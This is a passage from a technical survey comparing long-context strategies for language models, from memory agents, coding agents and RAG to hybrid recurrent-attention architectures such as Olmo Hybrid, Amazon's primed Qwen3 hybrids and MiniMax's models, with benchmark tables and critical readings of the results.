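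MemAgent (2025) instead starts with the question. The model reads the text one chunk at a time, together with the question and its notes so far, and rewrites those notes, which have a limited length, after each chunk. It is in effect a recurrent model whose state is ordinary text. With chunks of 5,000 tokens and notes of up to 1,000, a text of 1M tokens takes about 210 rounds, in which the model may write up to 210,000 tokens. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the rounds have to run one after another, and a second question requires another complete reading. A running count fits easily into the notes, but a mistake in one round can carry over to all later ones.

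### Letting the model write code

With a recursive language model, a program stores the long text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's input. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, search it for words or cut it into pieces. The code can also call the model again on a piece and use the answer. To count the spam among 2,000 messages, the model could split them into 40 batches of 50, have a separate call count each batch, and add up the results in Python. Python adds exactly, so errors can come only from the splitting and the counting within a batch.

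Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex similarly use ordinary search commands and scripts to work with a text stored as a file. Wen and colleagues use a simpler form of this idea to prove that a search tool removes the theoretical limits of a recurrent model.

Cao and colleagues compared these methods using GPT-5 for each. The search agent could search repeatedly, and ordinary RAG returned ten 300-word chunks. The table shows the score and average cost per question on three benchmarks, including both parts of Oolong, which mostly requires counting across a whole text.

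| GPT-5 with… | Oolong-synth | Oolong-real | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 59.2%, $1.42 | 22.5%, $0.77 | 61.0%, $0.43 |
| RAG | 45.5%, $0.05 | 13.4%, $0.03 | 50.5%, $0.02 |
| Search agent | 31.4%, $0.09 | 19.1%, $0.17 | 59.0%, $0.06 |
| Recursive language model | 64.4%, $0.92 | 23.1%, $0.09 | 54.0%, $0.36 |
| Coding agent (Codex) | 71.8%, $0.19 | 33.7%, $0.42 | 61.5%, $0.13 |

On LongBench v2, where a few passages usually suffice, repeated searching almost matches the full text at about an eighth of the cost. On Oolong-synth, repeated searching does worse than a single search and far worse than the full text. RAG scores 45.5% on Oolong-synth while reading only about 4,000 tokens, but the test includes texts as short as 1,000 tokens, which ten chunks cover completely, and a model can sometimes guess which of a few labels is the most common.

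In the full-text baseline, GPT-5 read texts longer than 200,000 tokens in overlapping windows of that length, then merged its answers from each window. The comparison therefore can't show how well a model that reads millions of tokens at once would do.

The coding agent's lead on Oolong doesn't come from careful reading either. In one case, it had to find the user with the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences. It wrote a script to search for words such as "no", "not" and "never", then checked some of the results and added more patterns. This takes little compute and covers the whole text, but it can't reliably recognise a contradiction that matches none of the patterns.

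In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) try to ensure that agents read every entry. A main agent writes a script that starts many agents in parallel, each responsible for one entry or a group of entries. Each has its own context, can use search and code, and can start more agents if necessary. The agents write their results to a shared file, and the script combines them.

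This system scored 81.4% with GPT-5 and 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 199 Oolong-synth questions about texts of 1K to 4M tokens, which averaged 629,000. Lumer and colleagues took the other methods' scores from Cao and colleagues, who report 200 questions and an average of 536,000 tokens, so the two sets of questions may differ. If we treat them as independent samples, the 9.6-point lead over Codex has a margin of error of about eight points. The new system is probably better, but by how much is uncertain.

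Scores still fell with length when the text was divided. The GPT-5 version averaged 93% over the seven lengths up to 64K tokens and 66% over the six from 131K to 4M. Claude's average fell less, from 94% to 85%. Questions with a numerical answer were harder than most, at 69% with GPT-5, partly because an answer that is off by one loses a quarter of the points. Lumer and colleagues also blame cases in which the main agent answered directly instead of starting other agents, mostly with long texts. But they write elsewhere that every run produced a script that started agents, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

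They did not measure token counts or running time with GPT-5. If each agent reads only its own entries, together they read the text about once, plus each agent's instructions. If the agents all reread a large shared part of the document, as Lumer and colleagues' discussion of costs suggests, the total could be many times the length of the text. Storing and reusing the cache for the shared part would reduce the computation needed.

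### Is RAG suited to the middle?

Ordinary RAG with a single search fits better at the retrieval end than between retrieval and holistic understanding, where Yang places RAG. It comes closest to matching the full text when one passage contains the answer. Questions that compare or link two passages belong in the middle, and on these RAG scored 15 to 33 points below the full text in *LaRA* with the three stronger models. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) also recommends RAG when the evidence is sparse and long contexts when it is spread evenly over several documents.

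Yang's description is much more accurate for systems that search repeatedly. Q-RAG did best on linked facts, and GPT-5 as a search agent scored within two points of reading the full text on LongBench v2. Repeated search also works on collections that no model can read at once. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions about 100,000 web documents, GPT-5 scored 65% with a single search, 72.5% as a search agent and 88.5% with Codex. Codex did worse when Cao and colleagues added a standard retrieval tool, perhaps because it then made fewer searches of its own.

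The systems that do well at counting go through the whole text, with code or with many separate calls, and combine the results. Yang doubts the value of this divide-and-conquer approach for holistic tasks, but on Oolong-synth it beat both RAG and the available full-text baseline. The entries in Oolong-synth are short and independent, so the text is easy to divide. The results therefore don't show whether the same systems could follow the plot of a long novel, where one chapter may change the meaning of another.

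## Do models that mix recurrence and attention keep the strengths of both?

Hybrid models keep most of a transformer's recall while using a half to a tenth of its cache. In the best-controlled comparison with full attention, replacing half the attention layers lowered the average score on long texts by about 3%. There is much less evidence on whether hybrids understand a whole text well, because most tests are retrieval tasks. One large developer, MiniMax, built a hybrid and then went back to full attention because the hybrid was worse at multi-step reasoning.

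### Common layouts and what they save

Most hybrids repeat a fixed pattern, such as three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer, so each kind of layer works on the output of the other.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Cache compared with attention in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 1 in 4 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gated DeltaNet | 16 of 64 | 25% |
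| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 | 25% |
| Granite 4.0-H | Mamba-2 | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Amazon's converted Qwen3-8B | Gated KalmaNet, Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 | 18 of 36 | 50% |

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) describes the layouts of Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models, with up to 56 billion parameters, also combine Mamba-2 with a few attention layers.

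A hybrid's cache still grows with the text. In the worked example, the cache takes 4 GiB per attention layer at 1M tokens. At that length, a 40-layer model needs 160 GiB with attention in every layer, 40 GiB with attention in one layer out of four (the 3:1 hybrid), and 16 GiB with four attention layers in total (the Granite layout). These sizes are proportional to the length of the text, so the 3:1 hybrid reaches 160 GiB at 4M tokens and the Granite layout at 10M.

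### Olmo Hybrid and the model it replaced

Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a model of about the same size without recurrent layers. Both models were trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, then on longer texts. In this second stage, the YaRN method stretches the attention layers' position codes to cover greater lengths. Another method, DroPE, removes the codes late in training.

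| Average RULER score (%) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 64K tokens, the released hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points, but with the same position method it leads by only 6.0. The other 8.1 points come from DroPE, which removes the position codes. This should suit a hybrid, because its recurrent layers already track token order. The comparison doesn't include Olmo 3 with DroPE, so we can't tell from it how much a model without recurrent layers would gain. With either method, the hybrid scores about three points below Olmo 3 at 4K tokens.

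Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both have full attention in a quarter of their layers. In the other layers, Olmo 3 uses sliding windows of the last 4,096 tokens, while Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet. The result suggests that a recurrent state supplements full attention better than a window does, with about a fifteenth of the memory, but it does not show that the hybrid would beat a model with full attention in every layer. Training also differed slightly, since the hybrid's middle stage used batches twice as large and merged two separate runs.

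The hybrid's advantage extends beyond long texts. It reached Olmo 3's score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens. After the training stage with longer texts, it scored 41.7% on the harder MMLU Pro, compared with 37.2% for Olmo 3. The two models were about equal on mathematics.

Removing position codes can weaken a model in ways that its average RULER score doesn't show. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) studied how models find an item in a list, which they can do by its place or by its content. In small models with otherwise similar training, removing the codes from the full-attention layers halved the use of place relative to content. These models were better at finding several needles and at answering questions, but worse at distinguishing similar keys. Purely recurrent models also have trouble with similar keys, so a hybrid without position codes might be especially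 weak there. But the other layers in this experiment used sliding windows, so the effect may not carry over to recurrent hybrids.

Whether recurrent layers outperform windowed attention also depends on training. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained small models with full attention in a quarter of the layers and either recurrence or a 128-token attention window in the rest. The window models did better on longer texts after training on texts of 4K tokens, but the recurrent hybrids did better after further training on texts of 32K tokens.

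### A comparison with full attention in every layer

Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who work at Amazon, provide a more direct test of what a hybrid gives up. Their method, Priming, turns a finished transformer into a hybrid in three steps:

1. Replace half the attention layers with recurrent layers, and copy the old query, key and value matrices into the new layers.
2. Train the recurrent layers so that the hybrid's final output matches the transformer's.
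3. Train the whole hybrid on long documents and on instructions or worked solutions.

The process uses less than 0.5% as many tokens as the transformer's original training. The baseline is the same transformer, Qwen3-8B, with attention in every layer and the same training in the third step.

| Average score of the 8B models | Long texts | Short tasks | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1 | 71.2 | 57.4 |
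| Hybrid with Gated KalmaNet | 48.6 | 69.2 | 56.8 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 48.4 | 69.1 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 47.0 | 68.0 | not tested |

The long-text score combines seven tasks from HELMET, MRCR and BABILong at lengths from 8K to 128K tokens, and results at 128K make up more than half of it. The best three hybrids lost 1.4 to 1.7 points. One of them, which adds a sliding window to each recurrent layer, matched the transformer on short tasks. A hybrid with windows but no recurrence did at least 5.5% worse on long texts than every recurrent hybrid, although its windows took up more memory than the recurrent states. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrids' long-text score was about 5% below the transformer's, so the gap did not shrink with size.

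The last column comes from separate versions of the models, trained to reason step by step. Among these versions, the Gated KalmaNet hybrid fell furthest behind the transformer on a test of calling software tools correctly, part of which spans several turns. It scored 3.6 points lower at 8B and 3.0 points lower at 32B, while its average was only about a point lower at either size.

The baseline makes the comparison fair, but it is weaker than the model Alibaba released. Amazon's *GKA-primed-HQwen3-8B-Instruct*, the model card for one of the hybrids, lists 76.5% on short tasks for the original Qwen3-8B. The final training lowered this to 71.2%, mostly because mathematics scores fell. Converting the original model this way would therefore lower its short-task score by about seven points, only two of them because of the hybrid design.

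The same card shows when a hybrid saves time:

| Compared with the transformer | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding speed, Gated KalmaNet | 1.78× | 1.77× | 1.89× | 2.23× |
| Decoding speed, Gated DeltaNet | 1.95× | 1.95× | 2.01× | 2.33× |
| Wait for the first token, Gated KalmaNet | 1.26× | 1.18× | 1.06× | 0.85× |
| Wait for the first token, Gated DeltaNet | 1.00× | 0.95× | 0.85× | 0.74× |

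The decoding figures measure the combined output of all the conversations that fit in the chips' memory at once. Halving the cache makes room for about twice as many conversations, which is how the gain can exceed a factor of two. A single user would notice less of a difference. For prefill, the Gated KalmaNet hybrid is slower than the transformer up to 64K tokens, because the extra computation in its recurrent layers outweighs the saving in attention. The decoding speed-up is smaller in the 32B models, at 1.3 to 2.1 times, because the feed-forward networks take up more of the total time.

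### Recall depends on which layers keep attention

To decide which attention layers to keep, Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited one layer at a time to a 2,048-token window and measured how much the model's scores fell on five long-text tasks. Limiting a few of the layers lowered scores far more than limiting the others. In Qwen3-8B, these layers were in the middle of the network, and in Qwen3-32B they were somewhat later, without a regular pattern. Limiting the early layers barely lowered the scores.

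The researchers then compared hybrids that kept attention in the most important half of the layers with hybrids that kept it in every second layer. The table shows how much of the transformer's score at 128K tokens each type retained, averaged over three kinds of recurrent layer. These hybrids were trained more simply than those in the main comparison.

| Layers that keep attention | Synthetic recall | All long-text tasks |
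|---|---|---|
| The most important half | 89% | 82% |
| Every second layer | 41% | 52% |

When the attention layers are evenly spaced, recall drops more than average performance does, as one would expect if the recurrent layers lose details. But a few well-placed attention layers can protect recall. Hybrids built this way keep more of their recall than of their other abilities, which account for most of the remaining gap.

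The rest of the gap is not necessarily in holistic tasks, because the average includes summarization but also MRCR, BABILong and answering questions from retrieved passages, which are closer to retrieval. The choice of layers also favoured recall, since it was based on five tasks that included synthetic recall but not summarization. Still, the result does not support the idea that a hybrid's recurrent layers make up on holistic tasks for what they lose on retrieval.

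The type of recurrent layer affects recall too, even though half the layers still use attention. On RULER's needle tasks at 128K tokens, the hybrid with Gated KalmaNet scored 91.5%, compared with 85.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 74.7% for Mamba-2. The gap shrank on BABILong, where the model also has to reason about what it finds. There, all three hybrids scored between 33% and 36%, within 2.4 points of each other.

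All of these hybrids failed on texts much longer than those they were trained on. The Gated KalmaNet model's needle score fell from 91.5% at 128K tokens to 32.9% at 256K and zero at 512K. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recovered part of the loss without further training. They split the text into chunks of 128K tokens, processed each separately, joined the caches and averaged the recurrent states. Combined with stretched position codes, this method raised the scores to 70.7% at 256K and 46.3% at 512K. Stretching the codes alone raised them to 64.5% and 32.8%.

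This is isolated-block attention with a recurrent component, and it should have the same weakness when the order of the chunks matters. Averaging the states can also give wrong totals. If three chunks contain 4, 7 and 2 dice rolls and a number in the state counts them, the averaged state holds 4.3 instead of 13. The researchers recommend the method mainly for recalling facts.

### How the layers divide the work

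In the hybrids that Zeng and colleagues examined, attention layers perform the lookup, but recurrent layers largely determine what they look up. The prompts contained eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, three parts of the network do most of the work:

- The first three recurrent layers preserve which token is which. Without them, the model got 1% of the answers right.
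- Three recurrent layers in the middle prepare the query for the item in question.
- The attention layer right after them, the 20th of 32, compares this query with the keys and reads out the value.

To test the second step, the researchers gave the model a prompt that asked about one key, such as "banana", and took the output of the middle recurrent layers at the end of the prompt. They then inserted this output into a prompt that had the same list but asked about "ginger". The model gave the value of "banana" in 99% of cases. Inserting the output of any other group of recurrent layers never changed the answer.

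When the researchers removed the middle layers, the attention layer put 6% of its weight on the right pair instead of 83%. The model still answered correctly because later attention layers found the value. Smaller models have less redundancy. Removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the 1-billion-parameter Granite model. The division of labour also seems to be general, since Granite still answered over 90% of the questions correctly when these layers were replaced with those from Qwen3.5, even though the two models use different recurrent designs.

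These results fit Li and Merrill's hypothesis that recurrent layers track the situation and attention looks up exact words. They also help explain how a hybrid can work with few attention layers, because the recurrent layers do part of the retrieval without storing the whole text. But the prompts were very short, so the experiment doesn't test whether the recurrent layers can still prepare the right query after 100,000 tokens of other text.

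Mixing the two kinds of layer can work better than using either alone. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 150 million parameters to find a two-token phrase in a random sequence and output the three tokens after it. The best hybrids learned this from fewer examples than a transformer and from about a tenth as many as a purely recurrent model. After training on sequences of up to 100 tokens, they remained almost perfect on longer ones until the length approached 1,000. Adding one attention layer after every four recurrent ones greatly improved on pure recurrence, but the hybrid needed more frequent attention layers to beat the transformer.

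In a second task, the models received a single token and had to name its position in the sequence. The ranking reversed, with the transformer learning faster than the hybrids. Models with recurrent layers first learned the positions near the beginning and end and only gradually those in between, while the transformer learned them all at about the same rate. So a hybrid can inherit a weakness from its recurrent layers even when its attention layers have access to every token. Both tasks use meaningless tokens, so it's unclear how much this matters for questions about where or when something happens in a real document.

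### Fine-tuning can damage recall

A hybrid's recall depends on only a few attention layers, so later training that changes those layers can damage it. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained hybrids on step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. The models got better at mathematics but much worse at finding details planted in long texts. In the worst case the paper highlights, HypeNet-9B's score on one such task at 256K tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%.

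Zhou and colleagues trace the damage to the matrices that produce queries and keys. In a worked solution, each step depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training rewards attention to nearby tokens. The researchers measured the training signal for attention scores and found that it fades roughly exponentially with distance. Queries and keys therefore adapt to short distances, and the layer stops finding distant text. The value matrices, which determine what the layer passes on once it has found a token, still benefit from the training.

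This explanation suggests a simple repair. The researchers restored the query and key matrices of the attention layers to their values before fine-tuning and kept all the other fine-tuned weights. This takes no training and preserves most of the improvement in mathematics. On a harder needle task at 256K tokens, it raised the score of the fine-tuned HypeNet-5B from 65.4% to 76.4%.

HypeNet and Jet-Nemotron, the other model in the study, were both converted from transformers, so hybrids that had attention and recurrence from the start may be more robust. The same training should also pull a transformer's attention towards nearby text, since nothing in the explanation is specific to hybrids. But a transformer has more attention layers that could compensate, as other heads partly did when Bick and colleagues removed single heads from Llama. A base model's long-context score may not hold for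 a version with extra training in reasoning.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used Lightning Attention in most layers of its model MiniMax-Text-01. This is a form of linear attention with decay but without the delta rule. In October 2025, the company released M2, which has full attention in all 62 layers, as Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. The lead of the model's pre-training, Haohai Sun, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

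While developing the hybrid, MiniMax relied on four benchmarks that were standard at the time: MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on all of them. At a larger scale, however, MiniMax found "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks". The team developed measurements for this weakness and used them to improve the hybrid. But fixing one known weakness doesn't rule out others, and Sun describes good evaluation as one of the hardest problems in developing language models.

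Other results make this account plausible. Allen-Zhu's recurrent models also matched transformers on standard benchmarks but fell far behind on the birth-year test. Amazon's hybrids lost the most on tool use, another task that can require combining information from several turns. A small disadvantage on each fact also grows over a chain of facts, and RAG often fails for the same reason when a question needs many passages.

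MiniMax also tested a hybrid with sliding windows for M2. According to *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* (2026), it did much worse on retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and agent tasks beyond 32K tokens. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* groups this with the failure of Lightning Attention, but the window result is only weak evidence against recurrence. A window layer has no direct access to older text, and both Olmo Hybrid and the Amazon models did better with recurrent layers than with windows.

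Within days of MiniMax's explanation, Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Moonshot reports better results than full attention under the same training conditions, a cache up to 75% smaller, and up to six times the decoding throughput at 1M tokens. The cache is smaller because only one layer in four uses full attention, but the reported quality gain conflicts with MiniMax's experience. The recurrent layers may explain the difference, since Kimi Delta Attention uses the delta rule and MiniMax's Lightning Attention doesn't. In the Amazon study, hybrids with the delta rule also did better than those with Mamba-2, which only has decay.

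Moonshot AI has since used the same kind of layer in Kimi K3, which has about twelve times as many parameters as M2, so a hybrid can be competitive at large scale. K3 could still have the weakness that MiniMax described. It has no full-attention counterpart with the same training, so we can't compare the two to see how the recurrent layers affect performance.

MiniMax's next model, M3, reaches a context of 1M tokens by using sparse attention instead of returning to recurrence. According to MiniMax's model card, at that length M3 is 9 times as fast as M2 in prefill and 15 times as fast in decoding.
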